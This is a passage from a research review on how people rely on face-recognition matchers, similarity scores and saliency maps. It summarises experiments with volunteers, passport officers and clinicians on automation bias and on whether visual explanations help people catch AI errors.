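If so, labels should reduce d′. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) tested this with 376 volunteers, but excluded 33 of them for misjudging photographs of celebrities. Everyone judged the same 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper. One group saw no labels. The others saw "same person" or "different people" beside each pair, and were told that either a computer or a human had made the decision. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half, so the labels contained no information.

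| Label | True matches accepted | False matches accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The differences in d′ (sensitivity) were within the margin of error, but c (the response criterion) was clearly lower when the label was "same person" than when it was "different people". Howard and colleagues conclude that people could tell the faces apart equally well, but that the label changed how alike two faces had to look before people answered "same". However, the margins of error were wide enough to hide a modest loss of sensitivity.

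More volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces (18 per cent) than said they distrusted computers' ability (8 per cent). Yet the labels had almost the same effect whether they were attributed to a person or a computer. This is another reason not to treat stated trust as a measure of how much someone relies on a machine.

Lowering the cut-off after a "same person" verdict is reasonable if the matcher is nearly always right, but it makes reviewers more likely to accept the few pairs where that verdict is wrong. In this experiment, the label "same person" raised acceptance of false matches by 6 percentage points compared with no label. A similar rise in the search of a million faces would increase the expected number of wrong acceptances from 2.1 to 2.7.

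### More accurate overall, but not on the matcher's errors

Carragher and Hancock ran five experiments with a total of 608 people. Participants first judged 84 pairs alone, then another 84 with a matcher's verdict on the screen, while a control group worked without help throughout. The researchers based the verdicts on a real matcher, but it classified every pair correctly. To create errors, they reversed some of its verdicts, in most cases those on the pairs closest to its threshold. The results for the people who received help were as follows:

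| Matcher's accuracy | Condition | People alone | People with the matcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | Verdict only | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| 97.6% | Verdict and similarity score | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| 92.9% | Participants knew its accuracy | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| 92.9% | Participants did not know its accuracy | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| 54.8% | Participants knew its accuracy | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| 54.8% | Participants did not know its accuracy | 76.0% | 75.0% |
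| 90.5% | Errors on pairs that people find easy | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| 90.5% | Errors on pairs that people find hard | 76.5% | 83.1% |

Accurate advice helped considerably, while the control groups did not improve. Poor advice did no measurable harm overall, even when people didn't know it was poor, so they were not following it blindly. But no group was as accurate as a good matcher working alone.

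Most of the shortfall came from underreliance. In the first experiment, people with the matcher's help got 16.5 per cent of pairs wrong. The matcher was wrong on only 2.4 per cent, so people must have overruled a correct verdict on at least 14 per cent of pairs. They did this even though the researchers had told them exactly how accurate the matcher was.

People also followed some of the matcher's errors. When it wrongly declared a match, their accuracy on those pairs was about 15 percentage points lower than when they judged the pairs unaided. Accuracy in the control group also fell by about 3 points, so the effect was about 12 points. That is twice the effect of the random labels, but it is based on only two pairs of faces.

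The last experiment gave participants their best chance to catch errors, because one version of the matcher was wrong only on pairs that at least 89 per cent of people had judged correctly without help. Carragher and Hancock expected participants to correct these obvious mistakes and so outperform the matcher. But accuracy on those pairs fell, and participants still did worse than the matcher alone. Wrong verdicts reduced accuracy even more on the hard pairs.

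Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025), in *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching*, also found that on harder pairs, people were more easily misled by a machine's bad suggestions and less able to tell a good machine from a bad one. They recruited 320 people to judge 30 pairs each. Most participants gave an answer, saw the machine's suggestion and could then change their mind. Depending on the group, the machine was right 95, 50 or 5 per cent of the time, or its accuracy changed during the task. A modern matcher's false matches are mostly hard pairs, so reviewers will often see its errors on pairs where they are more easily misled.

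Telling people how accurate the matcher is does not seem to solve the problem. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments separate from those on timing. In the first, 94 people saw verdicts from a real matcher that was right on about 93 per cent of pairs. The researchers described the matcher as 95 per cent accurate, 70 per cent accurate or of unknown accuracy. People's accuracy did not differ significantly between these descriptions. Whatever the description, they were less accurate on the pairs the matcher got wrong, by 19 percentage points on average. Some of that gap probably reflects the difficulty of those pairs.

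Telling people to ignore the verdict isn't enough either. Kokje and colleagues report that in Fysh and Bindemann's study, people were more accurate with correct labels even when they were told to disregard the labels. After a round in which every label was correct and participants received feedback, they also made more errors when labels were wrong. A reviewer whose matcher is right for weeks at a time has a similar experience, but without the same regular feedback.

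### Does a similarity score help people reject wrong advice?

A score could help because it shows how close the matcher came to giving the opposite answer. If the threshold is 0.50, a score of 0.52 deserves more suspicion than one of 0.95. Kokje and colleagues tested this in an experiment where the matcher's errors did cluster near its threshold, so the score gave information about likely errors that the verdict alone did not.

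Carragher and Hancock included this kind of warning in their second experiment. They told participants that the threshold was 0.50 and gave the one false match in each set of pairs a score of 0.55, closer to the threshold than any true match. People who saw scores and verdicts were not significantly more accurate overall than those who saw only verdicts in the first experiment.

Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, found that similarity scores can make people more cautious. They created 160 pairs of male faces to reflect the ethnic mix of London. Only 16 pairs showed different people, because impostors are rare at a real passport check. Participants rated each pair first without help and then with a face recognition system's output. One group of 54 saw its similarity score, and another group of 56 saw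 only "match" or "mismatch".

People who saw only the matcher's verdicts and people who saw its scores were almost equally able to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones (d′). But those who saw only verdicts became more inclined to say "match", which led to more errors on pairs showing different people. This tendency appeared even in the ratings they made before seeing the verdict on a pair, and most of it developed early in the session. People who saw scores adjusted their confidence less when a score was near the threshold, while those who saw only verdicts adjusted it by similar amounts whether the matcher's decision was close or clear.

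Mueller and colleagues recommend showing reviewers a score for this reason. But their matcher classified all 160 pairs correctly, so the experiment could not test whether a score helps people reject a wrong verdict. It does show that people understood the scores well enough to be more cautious about borderline decisions.

Kokje and colleagues tested whether similarity scores help people when the verdict is wrong, using errors made by a real matcher. Each of 75 people judged 80 pairs with only the verdict and 80 with both the verdict and a percentage similarity. Six verdicts in each set were wrong. The percentage raised overall accuracy by 1.13 points, but it helped only when the verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, people did slightly worse with the percentage, though this difference could be due to chance.

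None of these experiments therefore shows that a similarity score helps people reject wrong advice. Kokje and colleagues suggest that the results differ because a score beside a verdict seems to increase confidence in the verdict, while a score alone prompts people to weigh the evidence. Researchers could check this by showing scores without verdicts for pairs that a matcher gets wrong.

A saliency map such as CorrRISE's may be even less useful as this kind of warning, because it does not show how far the score is above the threshold.

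Stewart and Kukucka tested scores that, unlike those in the experiments above, had no relation to the faces. They showed 149 people a real surveillance photograph of a robber alongside three candidate faces, none of them the robber's. The faces had "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84, which the researchers shuffled for each participant. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the face with the top score as more similar to the robber (4.21 on average) than the faces with the middle score (3.58) and the lowest (3.20).

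However, the scores did not affect whom people chose. Of the 110 participants who identified someone, about a third chose the person with each score, perhaps because all three numbers sound high. Participants may also have paid little attention, since 128 of the 149 made at least two mistakes on a six-item check of what they had seen.

Biographical details had a stronger effect in a second task with different photographs. Among the 84 people who identified someone, 51 per cent chose the candidate to whom the researchers had randomly assigned a record of similar crimes. The two tasks also differed in the race of the people shown, so comparing them does not establish that a criminal record is generally more persuasive than a number.

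Nearly three-quarters of participants in the task with scores accused an innocent man rather than choosing no one, even though pilot testing had suggested that the candidates did not look especially like the robber. The experiment had no group without scores, so it cannot show how much the scores contributed to these accusations.

### Passport officers, examiners and novices

All these experiments on verdicts and scores used members of the public or students. Professionals might do better, depending on the profession. On the candidate lists that White, Dunn and colleagues used, trained examiners did better than students but passport staff did not. Passport officers also differ widely from one another. Carragher and Hancock note that individual officers got between 57 and 95 per cent of pairs right in an earlier test.

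Mueller and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which German passport officers outperformed novices, although officers who had served longer did worse. Initial training may explain the officers' advantage, since length of service did not. According to Carragher and Hancock, a 2018 study of candidate lists found that both novices and professional reviewers made more errors as the lists grew longer.

Examiners may therefore be better at rejecting false matches, but a machine could still influence them. Stewart and Kukucka describe a 2019 study using a mock crime scene, in which misleading information affected experienced crime scene investigators as much as it affected students. Fingerprint examiners also changed their conclusions depending on the order of a candidate list. To test the machine's influence directly, researchers would need to give examiners cases that a face matcher actually got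 wrong, with and without its verdict.

Many of the people who use these systems are not examiners. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that only 5 per cent of FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it. Across seven agencies, untrained staff had run nearly 60,000 searches.

### Averaging two independent judgements

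People who see a matcher's verdict usually end up less accurate than the matcher alone, but averaging separate judgments from the person and the matcher can be more accurate than either. The person doesn't see the matcher's output before rating how likely a pair of images is to show the same face. Software then converts the matcher's score to the same scale and averages the two ratings. A 2018 study by Phillips and others reported gains from this method, and Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, have since worked out when it succeeds.

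A reanalysis used judgements of 84 pairs by 73 people, including 27 forensic examiners and 32 students. It measured accuracy as the chance that a random same-person pair receives a higher rating than a random different-person pair, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. The matcher scored 0.947.

Averaging a person's ratings with the matcher's helped most when the two were about equally accurate. If the person was much worse, their ratings mainly added errors. Someone could score up to about 0.09 below the matcher and still improve the result, because they made different mistakes. When the researchers averaged everyone's ratings with the matcher's, the mean score rose to 0.962, but a quarter of the combinations did worse than the matcher alone. When they averaged in only the people within that 0.09 limit and used the matcher's answer alone for the rest, the mean rose to 0.969.

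They repeated the analysis on the 2018 data, which covered 184 people and 20 difficult pairs. The matcher alone scored 0.958. Averaging its scores with everyone's ratings lowered the mean to 0.944, while selective averaging raised it to 0.975. The best limit was 0.188, twice as large as before. They found both limits using the same data they used to measure the gains, so a new group of reviewers might benefit less.

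An organisation that wanted to use this method would have to test its reviewers and might have to exclude many of them. The matchers in these studies were several years old. As matchers improve, fewer people will come close enough to their accuracy to help.

The tests also used a mixture of true and false pairs, while a reviewer of a police candidate list sees only faces that the matcher has already scored highly. The scores would be less useful for telling those faces apart, so averaging might achieve less. Carragher and Hancock add that the reviewer would still need a way to flag a glaring error, which an average could hide. A saliency map could help at that stage, but showing it earlier would reveal what the matcher had found and make the reviewer's judgement less independent of the matcher's.

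## What happened when people were given saliency maps

Only a few experiments have given saliency maps to people comparing two images, and two of these come fairly close to what a match reviewer does. One used a working search tool, but with hotel rooms instead of faces. The other used faces, but apparently didn't tell people what the matcher had decided. In most other experiments with saliency maps, people named what a single picture showed or guessed what an AI would call it.

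### Searching for a hotel

Wazzan and colleagues recruited 54 people on a college campus to use TraffickCam, the search engine that helps analysts identify hotel rooms. Each person received four photographs, two easy and two hard, and looked through the rooms that the system ranked as most similar. In the hard searches, the right hotel appeared less often or lower in the results, and rooms from other hotels closely resembled the photograph. Half the participants could press a button on any result to see a saliency map for that pair of pictures. The other half used the same tool without the button.

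Participants marked the rooms they thought might match, then ranked the hotels from most to least likely. Their score for each search was 1 divided by the rank they gave the right hotel, so ranking it second scored 0.5. Leaving it out scored 0. After each search, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| Average result | With maps | Without maps |
|---|---|---|
| Score, easy searches | 1.00 | 0.98 |
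| Score, hard searches | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Time, easy searches | 119 seconds | 98 seconds |
| Time, hard searches | 180 seconds | 162 seconds |
| Confidence, easy searches | 4.36 | 4.29 |
| Confidence, hard searches | 3.03 | 3.28 |

None of the differences between the two groups was statistically significant. Almost everyone solved the easy searches, so a benefit could have appeared only on the hard ones. Scores on those varied widely, giving the difference of 0.06 a margin of error of roughly 0.15. Maps might have raised scores by as much as 0.2 or lowered them by about 0.1. A very large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a modest one would be easy to miss with so few people and only two hard photographs.

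The analysis also left out nine of the 54 participants. Two had not submitted results for most of the searches. The other seven could have opened maps but never did, so Wazzan and colleagues dropped them and compared 19 people who had used maps with 26 who had no access to them. This weakens the comparison, because the group without maps still included people who would have ignored maps if offered them. If such people tend to be less careful, for example, removing them from only one group would make maps look more useful than they are. The seven were about a quarter of those with access to maps, which suggests that many reviewers might ignore an optional map.

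None of the participants was a trained image analyst, and all were using the tool for the first time. Wazzan and colleagues suggest that maps might become more useful with practice. The results of every search also seem to have included the right hotel, so participants never had to work out that none of the rooms matched. A police reviewer must do this when the person in the probe is not in the database.

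### Confirming a first impression

Before the searches, participants explained in a few sentences how they thought reverse image search worked. Wazzan and colleagues used the answers to divide them into 21 people who understood the technology well and 24 who did not. The well-informed group did significantly better on the hard searches but opened maps less often, an average of 4.2 times per person with access, compared with 7.9 in the less informed group.

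Five of the ten well-informed people with maps called them a key step in their approach. Three of the five first formed an opinion by comparing things like headboards and lamps, then opened the map "to confirm my thoughts", as one put it. This is a weak check, because the map colours similar parts red whether or not the match is right. Another participant opened the map only when it was unclear why the system had ranked a room so highly. This is closer to what developers hope for, because the participant started with a doubt.

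On the hard searches, however, well-informed participants with maps were less confident than those without (a median of 3 versus 4), although they were no less accurate. Wazzan and colleagues suggest that the maps interfered with strategies that already worked. The difference in confidence was one significant result among many comparisons, and it involved only 21 people.

Among less informed participants, however, those with maps selected an average of 8.1 of the system's results as possible matches, while those without maps selected 4.6. Only nine of the less informed participants had maps, so a few people who selected many results could account for the difference. Still, if people reviewing face matches reacted the same way, they would treat more strangers as possible suspects.

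After the experiment, people who had used maps described more clearly how the search engine compared pictures. They seem to have learned something about the system from the maps without becoming noticeably better at finding the hotel.

### Faces behind masks and sunglasses

*Fast and Interpretable Face Identification for Out-Of-Distribution Data Using Vision Transformers* (2023) reports much more encouraging results from a small experiment with faces. The researchers digitally added masks and sunglasses to the faces, then asked 21 graduate students whether each pair of pictures showed the same person. Each student judged 15 pairs without a map and 15 with each of three kinds of visual explanation.

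| What the students saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Faces only | 54.6% |
| Heatmap from a conventional network | 69.8% |
| Heatmap from a network that compares the two faces part by part | 74.0% |
| Correspondence explanation linking similar patches | 75.2% |

Without help, the students did little better than guessing, which the researchers put at 53.3 per cent. All three displays improved on this by at least 15 percentage points.

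But the improvement may have come from the matcher's answer rather than the explanation. In the condition without maps, the screen seems to have shown only the two faces and the question. The heatmaps coloured each part of one face by how similar it was to the whole of the other face, so a large red area probably suggested that the matcher found the two alike. Students who could barely see the faces could have inferred the matcher's answer from the colours.

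Their scores are consistent with this. On a separate set of masked faces, the two networks behind the heatmaps were right about 70.8 and 73.0 per cent of the time, very close to the students' scores with each network's heatmap. The students saw different photographs, so the similarity may be a coincidence. The researchers could have checked by showing another group the matcher's verdict without a map.

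Each condition also seems to have used a different set of 15 pairs, so some sets may have been easier than others. The results do not separate the pairs the matcher got right from those it got wrong, so they do not show whether the displays helped anyone catch its errors.

### Guessing ages with good, bad and random maps

A saliency map is less likely to reveal the answer when the task is to guess someone's age, because marking wrinkles in red does not indicate a specific age. Chu, Roy and Andreas used this task in an online experiment with 1,058 people (*Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, 2020). Participants guessed people's ages from photographs of their faces, in most cases with an AI's estimate also shown. About 83 people took part in each version of the experiment.

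All the estimates came from the same fairly accurate model, but different groups saw different maps. One group saw that model's real maps, which mainly marked the eyes, wrinkles and mouth. A second group saw maps from a flawed model that had learned to use the brightness of the background, so these often marked the wall behind the person as well as the face. A third group saw random blobs near the edge of the picture. If people used maps to judge whether to believe an estimate, the bad maps should have made them more sceptical.

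| What people saw | Average error |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 years |
| AI's estimate | 8.4 years |
| AI's estimate and its real map | 8.0 years |
| AI's estimate and a map from the flawed model | 8.5 years |
| AI's estimate and a random map | 8.7 years |
| AI's estimate, shown after people had made their own guess | 8.5 years |

Seeing the AI's estimate made people more accurate, but adding a saliency map of any quality made no significant difference. People shown random maps stayed about as close to the AI's estimates as people shown no map, even when the estimates were poor. The experiment could have missed a small effect, because its results are consistent with random maps moving people's guesses up to about a year and a half further from the AI's.

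Many participants did not seem to regard a senseless map as a reason for doubt. People rated the real maps 5.4 out of 7 for being understandable and reasonable, and the random ones 4.7. One person noticed that the AI had done badly at finding the face, but thought that "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". A face reviewer who reasoned this way would accept a match even if the map highlighted a hat brim.

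Asking people to guess before they saw the estimate did not help either. Their average error was 8.5 years, almost the same as when they saw the estimate from the start. This is weak evidence against the view that the order of review matters more than the display, at least for overall accuracy.

Chu and colleagues also tried showing maps without the AI's estimate, and these had little effect. Maps produced large gains for masked faces, and this difference fits the suspicion that those maps revealed the matcher's answer. The researchers then looked through 200 maps, noted which regions the model used most, and wrote a simple guide telling people to pay attention to the area around the eyes and to lines on the face. The guide helped more than the maps did. People who had it but no estimate improved their guesses by 1.2 years, compared with 1.8 years for people who saw the estimate. As in the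 experiment where a verbal hint helped people distinguish two actresses, researchers used maps to find out what mattered in general and then explained it in words.

### When the AI confuses two similar things

*How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (Shen and Huang, 2020) tested whether saliency maps help people understand an AI's mistakes. Online workers saw a picture with its correct label and were told that an algorithm had given it a different label. They had to pick the algorithm's wrong label from five options, four of which were random. Some workers also saw five saliency maps, made with three methods.

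The maps made people's guesses less accurate. In one experiment, accuracy was 81 per cent without maps and 73 per cent with them, but the two conditions used different pictures and many workers took part in both. Shen and Huang then ran a stricter version that used the same 200 new pictures in both conditions, with separate groups of workers. Accuracy was 73 per cent without maps and 63 per cent with them. Across the two experiments, 150 workers made 3,800 guesses.

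The researchers sorted the pictures by the likely cause of the AI's mistake. These are the results of the stricter experiment:

| Likely cause of the mistake | Pictures | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI confused two things that look alike | 112 | 84% | 66% |
| The AI used only part of the object | 44 | 52% | 57% |
| The AI named another object in the picture | 20 | 71% | 74% |
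| The AI relied on the background or setting | 18 | 59% | 41% |
| The "correct" label was itself wrong | 6 | 77% | 67% |

Lookalikes account for nearly all of the overall fall. Without a map, people could probably choose the option that most resembled the object in the picture, and the maps may have distracted them from doing so. Maps also made people worse at recognising errors caused by the background, which is surprising because a map should expose that kind of flaw. The increases in two of the other categories could be due to chance.

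Unlike the participants in this study, match reviewers do not know in advance that the machine is wrong, and they do not have to guess its answer. But most false matches between good photographs are also confusions between lookalikes, which the maps in this study made harder to understand.

### Checking an AI's labels for birds

Correspondence explanations have produced better results than heatmaps. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, people saw a picture with an AI's label and confidence, and judged whether the label was right. The label was wrong for about half of the pictures. About 60 people tested each kind of display on birds, and about 60 others tested it on everyday objects.

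Some saw no explanation. Others saw up to five similar pictures of the species the AI had named. In the correspondence versions, boxes also marked the five patches in each picture that the AI had matched to the new photograph. The results for birds were:

| Display | Wrong labels rejected | Right labels accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 41.2% | 89.9% | 65.5% |
| Similar pictures | 33.2% | About 96% (calculated) | 64.8% |
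| Similar pictures with linked patches (better version) | 53.5% | 86.0% | 69.7% |

People who saw only similar pictures rejected fewer wrong labels than people given no explanation, while those who also saw linked patches rejected more. When the researchers showed the same pictures without the boxes marking the patches, overall accuracy was only 65.7 per cent, so the links seem to have helped. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people became suspicious when the boxes fell on the background or on uninformative parts of the bird.

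In signal detection terms, most of this gain came from greater caution. Compared with no explanation, the linked patches raised d′, which measures how well people told right labels from wrong ones, only from about 1.05 to 1.17. They raised c more, from about −0.75 to −0.50, which means people became less willing to accept any label. These figures are rough because each group judged a different AI's answers.

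More caution is valuable when most of the machine's suggestions are wrong. If face reviewers changed in the same way, in a police search with 950 false candidates and 50 true ones they would correctly reject about 116 more of the false ones and wrongly reject about two more of the true ones. At a passport gate with 990 true pairs and 10 false ones, they would catch about one more impostor but turn away about 38 more genuine travellers.

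The display of linked patches did not help with everyday objects. People who saw it were right 77.2 or 78.9 per cent of the time, depending on the version, compared with 81.6 per cent for people given no explanation. Most people can recognise such objects without help, and the extra pictures may only have confused them.

Nguyen and colleagues also calculated how accurate people and AI would be as a team if the AI handled the pictures it was confident about and people judged the rest. For birds, the better correspondence version scored 85.5 per cent alone and 86.3 per cent with people's help. A conventional AI without explanations was more accurate, scoring 87.4 per cent alone and 87.5 per cent with people's help.

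In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) also used birds, but had people name the species before seeing the AI's suggestion, which makes it possible to tell whether the AI changed someone's mind. Each of the 274 participants judged 12 pictures, seven of which the AI identified correctly. After their first answer, they saw the suggestion alone or with a heatmap, two similar pictures, or both.

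| Shown with the AI's suggestion | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | Corrected a wrong answer when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.8% | 41.1% |
| Heatmap | 83.7% | 33.1% |
| Similar pictures | 79.3% | 49.0% |
| Both | 72.7% | 50.4% |

People with heatmaps did slightly worse on both measures than people without explanations, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Casolin and colleagues found that people tended to rely more on wrong advice when they saw either of the two displays with similar pictures.

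Everyone had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, as forensic scientists recommend. Those who then saw the suggestion alone usually kept a correct answer, but a persuasive display still seems to have led some people to abandon theirs. Answering first may therefore protect reviewers less if they see an explanation afterwards.

### Judging the picture or judging the AI

Some people in these experiments had to decide what a picture showed, while others had to work out what an AI would do or whether it had a fault. *Explaining Facial Expression Recognition* (2025) asked the same people both kinds of question. They looked at a face and said which emotion it showed, then which emotion a model would predict.

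In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies and found that this distinction explains many of the conflicting results on saliency maps. Of the 47 studies that compared maps with no explanation, 26 (55 per cent) found a benefit, 33 (70 per cent) found no effect and 14 (30 per cent) found a cost. These add up to more than 47 because many studies had several results, such as a benefit for one group of pictures and none for another.

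The counts show only that each kind of result is common. A study with one harmful condition counts as having found a cost, however large its benefits elsewhere. Müller also included small studies and ones with weak methods, and only about half of the 68 reported any statistical analysis. The pattern behind the counts is more useful:

| Task | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
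| Judging the picture | Maps sometimes helped | Maps did not help and could mislead |
| Judging the AI | Maps usually did not help and could mislead | Maps often helped, but not when the AI had confused lookalikes |

A simple explanation is that a map shows where the AI found its evidence. When the AI is right, the map can lead someone to the part of the picture that matters, such as a tumour on a scan. When the AI is wrong, the map leads them to the wrong place, or to something that only looks like a tumour. But a map that marks the wrong place is useful to someone checking whether the AI has a fault.

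Saliency maps were most consistently useful for finding faults in an AI, such as a tendency to rely on the background. Both experiments and interviews with developers support this. There is much less evidence that maps help people judge a picture when the AI is right. That evidence comes mainly from a study of doctors and a few experiments in which novices learned to tell similar categories apart.

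Müller describes a 2021 experiment on ordinary image labelling by Giang Nguyen, Daeyoung Kim and Anh Nguyen. Participants decided whether an AI's label was right, with about 30 people for each kind of explanation. Saliency maps did not help them with everyday objects. The maps also had no overall effect on difficult pictures of similar-looking animals, and made people less accurate when someone had altered those pictures to fool the AI. Experts in AI gained no more from the maps than other people did.

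In the HIVE study, participants had to choose the right label from four, with a saliency map for each. They did better than chance, but the labels were numbered, not named, so people had little besides the maps to help them choose. Maps for right and wrong answers looked almost identical. People found most explanations for wrong answers convincing and often accepted those answers.

### Which job does a match reviewer have?

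Müller's review left out studies of image retrieval, the kind of search that produces a candidate list, so applying its pattern to match review is an inference. A reviewer's job also involves both tasks, judging the pictures and judging the AI. The reviewer has to decide whether two photographs show the same person, but is there because the matcher may be wrong. A map could prompt them to ask, for example, why the AI gave so much weight to a pair of glasses.

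If reviewers think the task is about the pictures, the pattern suggests that maps will help mostly with true matches. This could be useful at a passport gate but would help little in a police search.

If reviewers instead ask whether the matcher has made a mistake, maps should help them more with false matches, but the benefit depends on the type of mistake. Müller found that maps helped people understand errors caused by irrelevant features, but not errors caused by a close resemblance between two categories. A reviewer might therefore catch a match based on glasses or a background and still accept a lookalike. Accepting lookalikes is thus a weakness of both approaches to the task.

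Saliency maps do not always reveal a face recognition model's faults, even to people looking for them. Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025), in *Do explanations expose bias?*, showed 40 people maps from pairs of models and asked them to compare the two. One model was trained on a balanced set of artificial faces. Two others were trained on sets in which either the light-skinned or the dark-skinned faces always looked straight at the camera, so one group appeared in fewer poses than the other.

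When the flaw concerned dark-skinned faces, people chose the fair model 52.8 per cent of the time, no better than chance. When it concerned light-skinned faces, they chose the biased model 58.1 per cent of the time, significantly more often than chance. Their confidence did not indicate which model was fair. A shortage of side views in the training data, unlike a model's reliance on hats, may not be obvious from any single map. The experiment tested people's opinions of the models, so it does not show how well they would have caught individual false matches.

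Müller found that maps helped people judging pictures most consistently when they were used in training. In two studies, novices who saw maps as feedback while learning to distinguish similar categories were more accurate in a later test. Reviewers could perhaps train in a similar way on known false matches, with maps showing where each pair differed. But a bird species keeps the same markings from one picture to the next, whereas each police search involves new faces, and the feature that distinguishes one pair of strangers may not help with another.

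## Evidence from professionals in medical imaging

Most people in the saliency-map experiments were students or online workers with little knowledge to help them judge a map. Doctors who read scans have spent years learning what healthy and diseased tissue looks like, so they should be harder to mislead. Researchers have shown hundreds of them advice from an AI, often with a map or a box marking part of the image. None of these doctors was checking an identity, so the results apply to face reviewers only by analogy.

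### How much experience protects a doctor

One of the clearest measurements of how AI suggestions affect radiologists comes from an experiment without saliency maps, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review reports that inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

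Doctors can also overrule an AI successfully. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* reports 86 occasions when at least five radiologists disagreed with an AI about a fracture, and the radiologists were right on 76. This count excludes any AI errors that most of the radiologists accepted, so it doesn't show how many they missed.

### A deliberately biased AI

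Regulators have recommended explanations to limit the harm from an AI's errors. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 study in the medical journal *JAMA* in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this idea. They recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. The clinicians reviewed the symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

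They judged two cases alone and six with an AI's predictions. Three of the six predictions came from a normal model and three from one that was systematically biased. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw image-based explanations. The accuracy figures below follow from the reported changes:

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from working alone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | Not applicable |
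| Normal AI | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Normal AI with explanations | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with explanations | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

Explanations did not undo the harm from the biased model. They recovered about 2.3 points of the 11.3 lost, and this difference could be due to chance (95 per cent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even at the top of that range, clinicians would have done about 4 points worse with the biased AI and its explanations than with no AI.

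Jabbour told the University of Michigan that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to convey. These clinicians were not radiologists, so some may not have known enough to recognise when an explanation made no sense.

### Boxes compared with similar cases

A 2024 experiment led from Johns Hopkins University included 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. The others worked in internal or emergency medicine, and just over four-fifths of participants were still in training. Each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a fictitious AI, which was right on six and wrong on two. Some saw a box around the part of the X-ray that had supposedly led to the advice, while others saw a typical example of the suggested diagnosis next to the patient's X-ray.

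| Result | Box | Similar case |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

When the advice was right, physicians did clearly better with boxes than with the other display. When it was wrong, the small difference between the two displays could be due to chance. But physicians with boxes were quicker to agree with the advice whether it was right or wrong, which the researchers describe as reliance without verification.

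In one case, the patient had a broken rib. When the AI's advice was correct, 64 per cent of physicians who were shown a box around the break diagnosed it, compared with 46 per cent of those who were shown a similar case. The box works somewhat like the highlighted route through a maze, because a doctor who looks there can see the break. When the AI wrongly suggested a lump in the lung, only 6 of 27 physicians who were shown a box made the right diagnosis, as did 2 of 31 who were shown a similar case.

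The experiment had no group that saw the advice without an explanation, so it cannot show whether either display was better than none. Three radiologists also made the boxes and chose the examples by hand, and real saliency maps are usually messier.

### Heatmaps on diseased and healthy eyes

In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019) used heatmaps from a working model. Ten ophthalmologists graded 1,796 retinal photographs of people with diabetes for damage caused by the disease. They graded without the model's help, with its predicted grades, or with both its predicted grades and a heatmap.

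| What the doctors saw | Moderate or worse disease detected | Patients correctly judged to be below that level |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 79.4% | 96.6% |
| Predicted grades | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Predicted grades and heatmap | 88.7% | 95.5% |

Nearly all the improvement came from the grades. On the full five-level scale, grades and heatmaps together made doctors more accurate for patients with the disease but less accurate for patients without it. A likely reason is that heatmaps draw attention to small marks that might be damage, and in a healthy eye those marks are harmless. If heatmaps had the same effect on face reviewers, they would help with true matches but cause mistakes on false ones.

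The heatmaps were more useful for some kinds of case. Taly, Joseph and colleagues (2019) report in *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* that heatmaps helped beyond the grades alone when the photograph was poor or the model was unsure about a diseased eye. The heatmaps also helped with signs of advanced disease that doctors often missed, such as scars from laser treatment, which an ophthalmologist can recognize once they notice them. This abstract seems to describe an earlier analysis of the same research.

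### Good explanations for wrong answers

A saliency map can mark real signs of disease even when the AI's diagnosis is wrong. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays with suggestions from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. Equal numbers of suggestions came with a saliency map, a written explanation, both or neither.

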